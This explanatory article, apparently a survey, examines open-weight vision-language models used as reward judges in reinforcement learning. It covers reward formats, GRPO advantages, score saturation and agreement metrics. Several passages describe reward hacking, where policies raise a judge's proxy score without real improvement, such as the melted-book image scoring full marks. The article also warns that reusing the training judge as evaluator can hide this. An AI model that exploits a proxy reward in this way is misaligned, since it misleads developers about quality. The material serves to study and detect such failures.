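# Open-source vision-language models as reward judges in reinforcement learning: agreement with human ratings and checks for evaluator bias

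## What does it mean for a vision-language model to supply the reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task, scoring the result, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring results become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, each attempt is a rollout, and the score is the reward. In chess the rules determine the score, but no such rules exist for a picture, a web page or the record of an agent booking a flight, so developers often use a second model to score these. The second model is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video frames together with text as input and outputs text. A VLM whose judgments serve as the reward is called a reward judge.

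Many of these judges are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their parameters and run them. To use one sensibly, a team has to know how closely its scores match human ratings, and whether they still match after thousands of training steps that push the policy towards higher scores.

### One training step

An image generator, the policy in this example, is given the prompt "a cup left of a book". It first draws several images, each from different random noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew 24 per prompt in *Flow-GRPO*, but this example uses four. In the first, a cup stands to the left of a book. In the second, it stands to the right. The third has a cup but no book. In the fourth, the cup is on the left, but the book's pages melt into the table top.

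The judge then scores each image. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark for how faithfully images follow their prompts, includes the instruction its judge receives during training. The judge gets the original prompt, one question and the image, and must reply only "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". Suppose there are three questions (is there a cup, is there a book, is the cup left of the book) and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. The first image scores 1, the second 0.67, the third 0.33 and the fourth 1.

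Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm used in Flow-GRPO, then compares each image's reward with the mean for its group, here 0.75. The first and fourth images score above the mean, the second a little below it and the third far below it. The algorithm updates the policy by adjusting the generator's parameters so that the drawing steps that produced the first and fourth images become slightly more probable and those that produced the other two slightly less probable.

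Liu and colleagues trained a type of generator that starts from noise and removes it in stages. The process is normally deterministic after the initial noise, so they added randomness at every stage to give the algorithm alternatives to compare. They also cut the number of stages during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times faster. The images were rougher, but this did no harm because only the comparison within a group matters. They also added a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

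The cycle then repeats with other prompts. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 5,600 steps for Flow-GRPO. The judge stays the same throughout, and the policy receives only the number, without any reasoning behind a "no".

### Why use a judge at all?

Reinforcement learning requires too many ratings for people to supply. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) scored 256 images per iteration (32 prompts with eight images each). At that rate, a training run of 5,600 steps would need about 1.4 million ratings. For agents that operate a computer, each rating is also slow. For *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 1,019 recorded runs, with three annotators per run and a second review of the disputed ones. The work took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run.

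For the cup and the book, a rule would be enough, because an object detector can find both objects and compare their positions. Flow-GRPO used this kind of reward for such prompts, giving part of it for the right number of objects and the rest for the right position or colour. The score of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.24 to 0.99 on the position prompts of GenEval, a test of image composition. But a detector can't score "a cosy reading corner", and it would accept the melted book as long as it still detected a book.

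Programs can check some other tasks. If the prompt asks for a sign with certain words on it, a program can read the sign and count the wrong letters. If an agent had to save a file, a program can look for the file. Such checks are hard to improve on where they exist, but someone has to write one for every task. Sun and colleagues also point out that these checks are useless for old recordings, because there is no live machine to inspect.

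The remaining alternative is a preference model, which learns from human choices between pairs of outputs and predicts which output people would prefer. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained one on about five million votes from Arena, a public site where users compare images without knowing which model made them. Such votes are much less informative about whether an image contains every requested object than about its general appeal. So they added a judge, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, which answered checklists that included 182,000 questions on requested content alone for 10,000 prompts. Their preference model is built on the same Qwen model with a scoring layer on top, so the two rewards differ much more in training and output format than in architecture.

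### Where the idea came from

Early work used CLIP, a model that turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers that are close together when the sentence fits the image. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this closeness as the reward in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2024). They rendered a simulated humanoid robot, compared the image with a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and trained the robot's policy on the result. "Zero-shot" means that they gave CLIP no extra training for the task.

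A human rater scored the robot's success rate at 100% on five of eight poses. The robot put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. Kneeling worked only with the largest public version of CLIP; the success rate was zero with each of three smaller versions. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, likewise found that larger models gave more accurate rewards. The reward was also sensitive to details unrelated to the task. With the simulator's original colours and camera, kneeling succeeded 36% of the time. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%.

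*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun et al., ICML 2024) asked a VLM for comparisons instead of scores. Given two images of the agent's surroundings and a description of the goal, the VLM wrote an analysis, then chose the image closer to the goal or gave no preference. These answers were used to train a separate reward model, which supplied the reward for training the policy. In seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to folding a cloth, the method did better than asking the VLM for a score between 0 and 1. In six of them, it did at least as well as using comparisons derived from the benchmark's hand-written reward. In the drawer-opening task, the reward model trained on direct scores stayed at zero, probably because the VLM had given most images a zero.

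Both papers used an earlier generation of models, so their numbers don't show how current judges perform. But the division between them has lasted. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) still described CLIP-style rewards as noisy and dependent on the wording of the task. Direct scoring has returned with stronger models. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) uses a fixed VLM judge to score every candidate image separately, on scales from 0 to 10.

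### The reward is a stand-in

The fourth image in the example received full marks, though few people would accept it. The developers wanted a good picture of a cup to the left of a book, but they measured the share of "yes" answers to three questions. That share is the proxy reward, a substitute for a goal that nobody can compute.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the goal as *r*\*(*x*, *y*) and the proxy as *r̃*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the prompt and *y* the output. The proxy gap is the difference:

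Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r*\*(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*)

For the melted book the gap is negative, since the proxy is higher than the image deserves. The effect on training depends on whether such errors across many images lean in one direction. If the judge passes and fails melted books at random, the reward is noisier and learning is slower. If it always passes them, melted books get the same reward as sound ones, so the reward doesn't push the policy to draw books properly. If it scores melted books higher than sound ones, training makes them more common.

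Reward hacking is a rise in the measured reward without a matching rise in what the reward was meant to measure. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites a narrower definition, under which optimising the measured reward must lower the expected value of the true objective. The wider definition also covers a policy whose scores keep rising after its images stop improving, which matters just as much to someone deciding when to stop a training run. When Ban and colleagues trained on a preference model alone, quality levelled off and then fell while the reward kept rising.

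Reward hacking doesn't require intent, although the word "hacking" suggests it. The algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable without access to the reasons for their scores. Early in training, outputs with a high proxy reward tend to be good. Later, the policy produces outputs unlike those the judge learned from, and a high reward may no longer indicate quality. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Detectors and checking programs are also proxies, so replacing the judge with a rule changes how the reward differs from real quality but doesn't eliminate the difference.

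### Reward, selector, evaluator

The same VLM can do three jobs, and papers often use the word "judge" for all of them. It can supply the reward while the policy trains. It can select among finished outputs, such as by picking the best of eight images to show a user. It can also evaluate the trained policy to produce the figures in a results table. Sun and colleagues list similar uses for judges of computer agents, where selection means filtering recorded runs into training data.

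The effect of a scoring error depends on the model's role. If a selector scores melted books too highly, it may choose them from the images the policy already generates, but it doesn't change the policy. The same error in a reward judge can change what the policy generates. In an evaluator, it doesn't affect the policy but makes the reported result wrong.

Using the same model as both reward judge and evaluator is risky because training has already raised the score used to check whether training worked. A melted book that the model accepted during training passes again in the test. The training judge is the model that a given policy trained against, while a held-out judge played no part in the training and only scores the result.

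In the humanoid experiments, CLIP supplied the reward and was also used to select the version of each policy to assess, which was the one with the highest CLIP reward. One of the authors then evaluated the selected versions. Rocamonde and colleagues called this protocol basic and possibly biased, and wrote that independent monitoring would be crucial for agents trained on automated feedback.

More recent papers separate the reward model from the evaluator in different ways. Ban and colleagues sent their trained models to Arena, where users voted blind. Their version of the image generator FLUX.2-dev scored 69 points above the original on the site's rating scale. For PromptEcho, Liu and colleagues trained image generators with rewards from the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B, then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to compare images from before and after training. Gemini chose the trained version of one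 generator in 61.5% of comparisons and the original in 34.7%. Gemini was held out of training, but the separation is incomplete because the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, which Qwen3-VL-32B had written.

### What open weights offer, and what they leave out

A closed model can serve well as a reward judge. In *Lens* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini returned a 1 or a 0 for each criterion an image had to meet. The reasons to use open weights are practical, and the first is price. According to Sun and colleagues, judging their 1,019 runs once cost about $45 with GPT-5.5 and $100 with Claude Opus 4.8. At those rates, a million verdicts would cost roughly $44,000 to $98,000. The open judges they trained cost 30 to 60 times less than the frontier models. Single images should be cheaper to judge than long agent runs, and small closed models are also cheap, so price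 alone is not a decisive reason to choose an open model. Access to closed models can also be limited. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4V for only one of the seven RL-VLM-F tasks because of its quota.

A downloaded model also stays fixed. If a provider updates a hosted model halfway through a run, the reward changes for reasons unrelated to the policy, and nobody can repeat the run later. A hosted model's name may also refer to different models over time. In July 2026, *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) found that "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The name kept pointing to that model throughout the study, which was of text judges, but it can be switched to another. *Who Drifted* (2026), also on text judges, warns that scores collected again from a later version would differ. *WATERFALL* (2026) notes that researchers also cannot fully see how a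 closed service prepares images for the model or where it routes a request.

Most models that papers call open-source have public weights but not public training data. In their comparison, Sun and colleagues label Kimi-K2.5 and the Qwen3-VL models "open weights", and only their own two judges "open weights + data". Without a reward judge's training data, nobody can rule out that it has already seen the images or human ratings later used to test it, or that a training judge and a held-out judge learned from the same material. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) gives three reasons for leaving closed judges out of its tests, and the third, that nobody can audit their training data, also applies to most open-weight judges.

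Its second reason concerns token probabilities. A VLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Two images may both get a "yes", one with a probability of 0.55 and the other with 0.99, and training can use the difference. PromptEcho takes its whole reward from such probabilities, without asking the judge for a verdict. Closed services increasingly restrict access to them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the newest release in several model families no longer provides them. PromptEcho also needs the probability of a text that the user supplies, here the original prompt. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support this for their chat models. Among companies that host open-weight models, it found one, Fireworks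 AI, that supported this reliably, so a team that wants this kind of reward may have to run the judge on its own machines.

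## How does a judge's verdict become a number to train on?

A vision-language model answers in text, but the training algorithm needs a number for every output. Developers can get this number from the judge in several ways, and their choice affects which models can serve as judges, how finely the reward separates similar images, and how closely the scores match human preferences.

### Reading a reward from the answer

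The simplest way is to ask the judge for a written score. *Mobile-R1* (Gu, Ai and colleagues, 2025) did this to train an agent that operates phone apps. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the user's instruction, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the screenshots. It replied with a reason and a score from 0 (nothing achieved) to 4 (task completed perfectly). A program extracted the score and divided it by 4 to get the reward. Any model that can follow the format can be the judge, including closed ones. But the program fails when an answer departs from the format, and because only five rewards are possible, attempts of somewhat different quality often get the same one.

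The yes-probability avoids this coarseness. The judge gets a question such as "Is the cup left of the book?", and the reward is the probability of a "yes". To choose its next token, a VLM first computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. With ℓ(yes) and ℓ(no) as the logits of the two answers, the reward is:

*p*(yes) = exp(ℓ(yes)) / [exp(ℓ(yes)) + exp(ℓ(no))]

A logit of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" gives a reward of 0.88, and raising the "yes" logit to 4 gives 0.98. This reward is a probability that measures how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no", which is not quite the same as quality. An excellent picture of an unusual scene may get a lower probability than a mediocre picture of a common one.

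The expected score applies the same idea to a rating scale. The judge has to rate the image from 0 to 5, but the program doesn't read the digit. It takes the logits of all six digits, converts them into probabilities, and computes the average score they imply:

*p*(*j*) = exp(ℓ(*j*)) / Σₘ exp(ℓ(*m*)), with *m* running from 0 to 5

expected score = Σⱼ *j* · *p*(*j*)

Suppose the probabilities are 0.1 for a 3, 0.7 for a 4 and 0.2 for a 5. The most likely written score is 4, but the expected score is 0.3 + 2.8 + 1.0 = 4.1. Dividing by 5 puts the reward between 0 and 1, here at 0.82. Like the yes-probability, this method needs access to token probabilities, so it can't be used with many closed models.

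In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two outputs but doesn't give either one a score. RL-VLM-F gets scores by training a separate reward model on the judge's choices. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of text-only models, includes a loss that shows how this can work. If the reward model gives the better item a score of *s*⁺ and the worse one *s*⁻, the loss is −log σ(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻), where σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the better item's score rises above the other's, so training on many pairs produces a scale. A team could also skip the reward model, compare every pair of outputs in a group, and reward each output for the share of its comparisons that it wins. The number of comparisons grows quickly with group size, from six for four images to 276 for 24.

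A checklist replaces the overall verdict with separate questions, like the three about the cup and the book. Three questions allow only four different rewards, and a checklist misses any flaw that no question covers, such as the melted pages. Using the probability of each "yes" makes the reward finer but still misses those flaws. Someone also has to weight the questions. With equal weights, a missing book lowers the reward no more than poor lighting does. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained combines a checklist with expected scores. It grades a piece of reasoning on five aspects, computes the expected grade for each, and adds them up with fixed weights. The final score is half this sum and half a direct prediction of overall quality.

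### A full example: changing clothes in a video

Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *InstructVVT*, used the expected score to train a video editor for virtual try-on. The editor takes a video of a person, a picture of a garment and an instruction, and has to return the same video with the person wearing the garment. After training the editor on examples, Shao and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, using the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge. They kept the judge's parameters fixed.

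For each edited video, the judge receives the garment picture, the original video, the edited video and the instruction. It receives only two frames per second of video, so it can miss a flicker between frames. Its prompt lists four criteria: the edit replaces the right clothing on the right person, the new clothing matches the garment, everything else stays the same, and the result looks natural and stable. The prompt describes only the two ends of the scale, 0 for a failed edit and 5 for an accurate one, and asks for a single digit. A program then takes the logits for the digits 0 to 5 at the first position of the answer, computes the expected score from them and divides it by 5. Training took 180 steps on 40 GPUs, ten of which only ran the judge.

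To check the judge against people, Shao and colleagues generated four videos for each of 100 test examples and asked annotators to rank them. The judge ordered 65.5% of the 600 resulting pairs (six per example) as the annotators did, compared with about 50% for guessing. Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations between the two sets of rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, were 0.368 and 0.310. The reward therefore carried information about human preferences, but it disagreed with the annotators on about one pair in three.

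Reinforcement learning raised this judge's average score for the editor from 0.686 to 0.719, but that is weak evidence of improvement by itself because the same judge was used in training. Of eight other automatic measures, six improved and two became slightly worse. In a separate study, 20 participants ranked the outputs of four systems on 50 examples. The new editor got 79.4% of first-place votes and the commercial editor Kling 1.6 got 13.6%, yet the judge's average for Kling was slightly higher, at 0.723. The judge's averages therefore didn't reflect the participants' clear preference for the new editor. Participants didn't rank the version from before reinforcement learning, so the vote can't show how much the reward contributed.

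### Comparing formats on the same images

Shao and colleagues took inspiration for their reward from *UniWorld-V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on image editing that tested several scoring formats against human preferences. Li, Liu and colleagues collected 800 edited images, four for each of 200 combinations of image and instruction. Annotators chose the better of two edits or called them equal. The table shows the share of these comparisons in which each method's preference matched the human one. In the right-hand column, the judge wrote out its reasoning before scoring.

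| Format | Score only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Written score | 60.82% | 62.37% |
| Yes-probability | 67.01% | not tested |
| Expected score | 74.74% | 63.40% |

UnifiedReward, a model trained specifically to supply rewards, reached 65.46%.

The written and expected scores differ mainly in how a program reads the answer, although the written scores ran from 1 to 5 and the expected scores used digits from 0 to 5. Ties probably explain part of the gap. When two edits both get a written 4, the method ranks neither higher, so it can't match the annotators' choice.

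Reasoning made the written score slightly more accurate but lowered the expected score's accuracy by 11 points. Li and colleagues suggest that after writing an explanation, a judge relies on that text more than on the image. There may also be a simpler reason. Once the judge has written that an edit is mostly correct with small flaws, almost all the probability falls on one digit, so the expected score is close to the written score. With reasoning, the two scores are similarly accurate, as we would expect if this were happening.

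The test probably used 194 pairs or a multiple of that, because all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 194. If it used 194, each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points. The expected score's lead over the written score would still be convincing, but its eight-point lead over the yes-probability would be less certain.

Li and colleagues then trained the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit with expected scores. The original editor scored 7.54 on GEdit-Bench, an image-editing benchmark. Training against a judge with 7 billion parameters raised the score to 7.66, and using a judge with 32 billion raised it to 7.74. Adding a filter that discards some groups of images, explained below, brought it to 7.76. All of these training runs used expected scores, so the results support using a larger judge but don't show that expected scores produce a better editor than written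 ones.

The smallest judge, with 3 billion parameters, led to reward hacking, with the editor's results straying from the source image. The spread of rewards collapsed early in training with the judges of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but stayed wide with the largest judge. Li and colleagues interpret the collapse as a sign that the editor had stopped exploring, but it would also occur if the smaller judges could no longer distinguish between the editor's outputs. In either case, an algorithm that learns from differences between the outputs' rewards has little to learn from.

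### From scores to advantages

In its standard form, which Gu and colleagues used for their phone agent, GRPO divides the difference between a reward and its group's mean by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean. The result is called the advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of output *i*, μ is the group's mean and σ, in this formula, is its standard deviation.

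Take four images with scores of 4, 4, 4 and 5. The mean is 4.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each image with a 4 gets (4 − 4.25) / 0.433 = −0.58, and the image with a 5 gets (5 − 4.25) / 0.433 = +1.73. Training makes the three images with a 4 less probable, even though 4 out of 5 is a good score. (Some programs compute the standard deviation with a slightly different formula, which gives −0.5 and +1.5.)

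| Scores in the group | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.3 | 0.148 | +0.17, −1.18, −0.51, +1.52 |
| 4.001, 3.999, 4.000, 4.003 | 0.00148 | +0.17, −1.18, −0.51, +1.52 |
| 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

When all four scores are 4, every difference from the mean is zero. Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero, so all the advantages are zero. The policy learns nothing from the group, and the time spent generating and judging those images is wasted. Groups like this become common with score saturation, where a judge gives nearly every output the same score, usually a high one. Saturation can get worse as training succeeds, because better outputs get scores near the top of the scale.

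Expected scores can break such ties. The four images in the third row might all have received a written 4, but their expected scores differ because the judge put different amounts of probability on 3 and 5.

The fourth row shows the risk of dividing by the standard deviation. Its differences are a hundred times smaller, but the advantages are identical because the standard deviation has shrunk by the same factor. A difference of 0.004 on a scale of 0 to 5 could easily come from an irrelevant detail of the image, yet after the division it moves the policy as much as a difference of 0.4. Written scores would have tied here, which would have been harmless.

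Li and colleagues illustrate this problem with the instruction "change the car to red". Most attempts succeed, the judge scores them all close to the maximum, and dividing by the group's own standard deviation turns tiny differences into large advantages. Their filter discards a group when its mean reward is above 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its spread is below 0.05. The filter keeps groups in which every edit fails about equally, though tiny differences between failures can be just as meaningless. Another option is to divide by a standard deviation computed over many groups, which keeps advantages small when a group's scores nearly tie. In the ablation, the filter added only 0.02 points to the benchmark score, which is thin evidence that it helps.

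### Which errors cancel

The last row of the table shows the first group scored by a judge who is one point stricter, and the advantages are the same. Han and colleagues prove this for any constant *c*. Adding *c* to every reward also raises the mean by *c*, so each reward's difference from the mean stays the same, as does the standard deviation. Under GRPO, a judge can therefore be too strict or too generous by a fixed amount without affecting training. That amount can vary between prompts, because the algorithm never compares images across prompts.

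A judge's generosity no longer cancels out once scores saturate at the top of the scale. If the scale stops at 5 and the judge is one point too generous, four images that should score 4, 4, 4 and 5 all get a 5, because the highest score can't rise to 6, so the best image doesn't stand out.

Whether a judge's generosity cancels out also depends on the algorithm. Shao and colleagues trained their video editor with DiffusionNFT, which uses a reward *r* between 0 and 1 as a weight. One part of its loss, weighted by *r*, pulls the generator towards a sampled video, and another, weighted by 1 − *r*, pushes it away. They describe putting the expected score directly into this formula, without subtracting a group mean. A generous judge then gives every video more weight as an example to follow, and this effect doesn't automatically cancel out. Li and colleagues used the same algorithm but subtracted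 the group mean first.

If the judge ranks images in the wrong order, neither algorithm cancels the error. Suppose the judge gives the image with the melted book a 5 and three sound images a 4. The image with the melted book then gets an advantage of +1.73, and training makes the sound images less probable. Subtracting a constant from every score can't fix this, because the error affects only one image.

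A constant judge is harmless only if something else can rank the outputs. Han and colleagues studied such a case with text models. One model, the planner, writes out reasoning for a problem, and a second, frozen model uses it to write a program or an answer, which an automatic check then marks as right or wrong. Half of the planner's reward comes from this result. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by the improvement in the second model's success rate compared with having no reasoning at all. If the quality score is the same constant *c* for every output in a group, the expected reward of output *i* is:

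0.5 *q*ᵢ + 0.5 *c* (*q*ᵢ − *q*₀) = 0.5 (1 + *c*) *q*ᵢ − 0.5 *c* *q*₀

Here *q*ᵢ is the success rate with reasoning *i* and *q*₀ is the rate without reasoning. Since *q*₀ and *c* are the same for the whole group, the order of the rewards depends only on *q*ᵢ, and the judge does not affect it.

They tested a similar case by replacing their trained reward model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model prompted with the same rubric. It gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged outputs. Average success on four coding benchmarks was 51.55% with this judge, 52.28% with no judge, and 54.89% with the trained reward model. The first two figures are close, as expected from the lemma. Saturation at this level would be much more damaging for a visual policy whose only reward is the judge's score. If the maximum scores were spread at random, about 83% of groups of four would be complete ties. In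 most of the others, the one output with a lower score would get an advantage of −1.73, whether or not it was really worse.

Gu and colleagues defended their judge by arguing that the group mean partly removes absolute scoring errors, so the order of the attempts within a group matters most. They also had three people rescore 30 recorded attempts without seeing GPT-4o's scores. The majority human score matched GPT-4o's exactly in 21 cases and differed by one level in the other nine. Spearman's correlation was 0.92, which Gu and colleagues took as direct support for the judge's ordering.

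The argument is sound, but the check doesn't quite test it, because the 30 attempts ranged from complete failures to perfect runs and were easy to put in order. A training group contained only four attempts at the same task, which might all deserve a 3 or a 4, so an error of one level can create a tie or reverse the order. If 30% of scores were off by one level at random, about three groups in four would contain at least one such error. The study of the video editor did compare outputs made from the same input, and its Spearman correlation was only 0.368. The two studies also used different judges and tasks, so the gap between 0.92 and 0.368 doesn't show that GPT-4o is the better judge. A check of GPT-4o also doesn't show how an open-weight model would score the same attempts.

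## How is a judge's agreement with human ratings measured?

A judge's measured agreement with human ratings depends on which outputs are sampled and which measure is used, because every measure misses some kinds of error.

| Measure | What it compares | Errors it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Distances from each rater's own mean | A constant offset, or a stretched or squeezed scale |
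| Spearman and Kendall correlation | Order | The same, plus any distortion of distances that keeps the order |
| Pairwise accuracy | Order within each pair | How far apart the two outputs were |
| Cohen's kappa | Labels, minus chance agreement | Whether the judge is too lenient or too strict |
| Weighted kappa | Labels, with partial credit for near misses | Frequent errors of one level |
| Intraclass correlation | Differences between items as a share of all variation in the scores | Disagreement between individual raters, if computed for their average |
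| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the recalls for successes and failures | Which of the two recalls is low |

### Scores and rankings

With *x* as the human scores and *y* as the judge's, Pearson's correlation is:

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)(*y*ᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − ȳ)²]

If people rate four images 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge rates every image one point higher. GRPO cancels this offset, but the offset still changes which images pass a rule that accepts scores of at least 4.

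Average error shows whether a judge tends to score higher or lower than people, which correlation doesn't measure. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two open-weight text judges score 300 short answers from 0 to 100. On average, Llama-3-8B scored the answers 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B nearly 10 points higher. Their Pearson correlations with the mean human score were also low, at 0.275 and 0.340. Yet both judges were very repeatable, with Llama giving the same score three times in a row for 97.3% of the answers, so testing a judge's repeatability can't replace comparing its scores with human ratings.

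Within one group of GRPO outputs, Pearson's correlation equals the average product of two advantages, the one computed from the judge's score and the one that human scores would have produced. In a mixed sample, however, a single extreme point can inflate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of automatic scores for translations, gives an example in which one such point raised Pearson's correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's was 0.82. A blank image that the judge and all the human raters score at zero could have the same effect.

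Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. Kendall's counts pairs. If the judge orders *C* pairs as people do and *D* pairs the other way, and there are no ties, then:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Pairwise accuracy is *C* / (*C* + *D*), where *C* is the number of pairs that the judge and the human raters order the same way and *D* is the number they order differently. Without ties, the Kendall correlation is twice the accuracy minus 1, so either measure can be calculated from the other. For example, Shao and colleagues reported an accuracy of 65.5% for their video judge, which is equivalent to the Kendall correlation of 0.310 they also reported.

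This equivalence doesn't hold when there are ties. Deutsch and colleagues give an example in which people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic scorer returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so its only error is swapping the last two. Another returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which ranks the first four translations even though people scored them equally. A common version of Kendall's correlation is almost the same for both scorers, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose a pairwise accuracy that also counts a pair as correct when both the people and the scorer give it a tie, which yields 93% and 60%. The 60% is more informative for a reward judge, because GRPO can turn differences that are absent from the human ratings into large advantages.

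Ties cause another problem for correlations. If a judge gives every output in a group the same score, the formula divides by zero, and researchers usually leave that group out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues exploited this by rounding one scorer's outputs into a few coarse bins, which raised its average correlation by a large margin because the groups that were hard to order dropped out. A saturated judge can benefit in the same way, so a validation study that averages correlations over prompts should report how many prompts it left out.

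### Pass or fail

Many judges of agents return only a pass or a fail. Suppose people and a judge both assess 100 recorded runs:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: success | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| People: failure | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 86 runs, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. People call 80% of runs successes and the judge passes 90%, so two unrelated raters with these habits would both say "pass" on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of runs and both say "fail" on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. Chance agreement is therefore 74%, and

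κ = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.46

A judge that passed everything would have a kappa of 0. This judge's kappa is 0.46, but that doesn't show whether it errs more by passing failures or by rejecting successes, which is essential to know when its verdicts are used as a reward. The judge recognises 78 of 80 successes (97.5% recall) but only 8 of 20 failures (40% recall). Its balanced accuracy, the mean of the two recalls, is about 69%. A judge with the recalls reversed would have the same balanced accuracy, but it would err mostly by withholding reward from good runs rather than by rewarding bad ones.

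Kappa also changes with the mix of successful and failed runs. Early in training, an agent may succeed only 20% of the time. With the same two recalls, the judge would then pass 39 of 40 successes and 96 of 160 failures. Balanced accuracy stays at 69%, but kappa falls to 0.20, and 71% of passes go to failed runs. A sample from a strong agent can therefore make a lenient judge look much safer than it would be with a weak agent.

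On a scale with several levels, plain kappa penalizes a judge equally for giving a 4 or a 1 when the human gave a 5. Weighted kappa increases the penalty with the distance between the two scores, usually in proportion to its square. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the text judge matched the human score exactly on only 66.7% of 135 examples, but it was within one level on 98.5%, and the weighted kappa was 0.84. That is good agreement for a benchmark average, but one-level errors can still change how responses rank within a training group.

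### Why pooling prompts misleads

GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, but most published correlations pool outputs from many prompts. The following example has two images from an easy prompt and two from a hard one.

| Image | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, first | 4 | 5 |
| Easy prompt, second | 5 | 4 |
| Hard prompt, first | 1 | 2 |
| Hard prompt, second | 2 | 1 |

Every image is one rank away from its human rank, so the squared rank differences add up to 4. Spearman's correlation for *n* items without ties is

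ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6

Pearson's correlation is even higher, at 0.8. But the judge scores the worse image higher for both prompts, so training would make the worse images more probable. All the apparent agreement comes from the judge giving higher scores to the easy prompt's images, which were better than the hard prompt's.

The fix is to subtract each prompt's mean from the human scores and from the judge's scores before correlating them. In this example, the correlation is then −1. Pairwise accuracy doesn't need this step if it counts only pairs from the same prompt, and in this example it is zero.

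Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared pooled and within-prompt correlations on 5,000 text prompts with four candidate answers each. The judge, GPT-5, had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores that came with the data, but only 0.27 within prompts. About three quarters of the variance in its scores lay between prompts. When it picked the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. The pooled correlation was also higher for each of five other judges, by between 0.08 (Llama-3.3-70B) and 0.20 (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

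Landesberg's main experiment compared answers mostly from different models or system prompts, and it tested selection without training any model. In a pilot with several answers from one generator, which is closer to reinforcement learning, the pooled correlation was 0.70, but the judge found the best of four answers only 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The pilot had just 24 prompts and used another model's scores as the reference, so it suggests a possible problem but doesn't reliably measure its size.

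Obviously bad outputs similarly inflate agreement. When Landesberg added one deliberately unhelpful answer per prompt, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82. The judge correctly ordered 98.2% of the new easy pairs, excluding ties, but its accuracy on the other pairs was 67.6%, no better than before.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a paper on translation, tests measures of agreement with a scorer that is given only the source sentence, not the translation. The scorer must give every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can agree with human ratings only on comparisons between sentences. Its agreement was zero under two measures and 0.262 under another. The same check would work for images if the judge were given the prompt without the picture. If its pooled correlation with human ratings hardly drops, that correlation mostly reflects how hard the prompts are.

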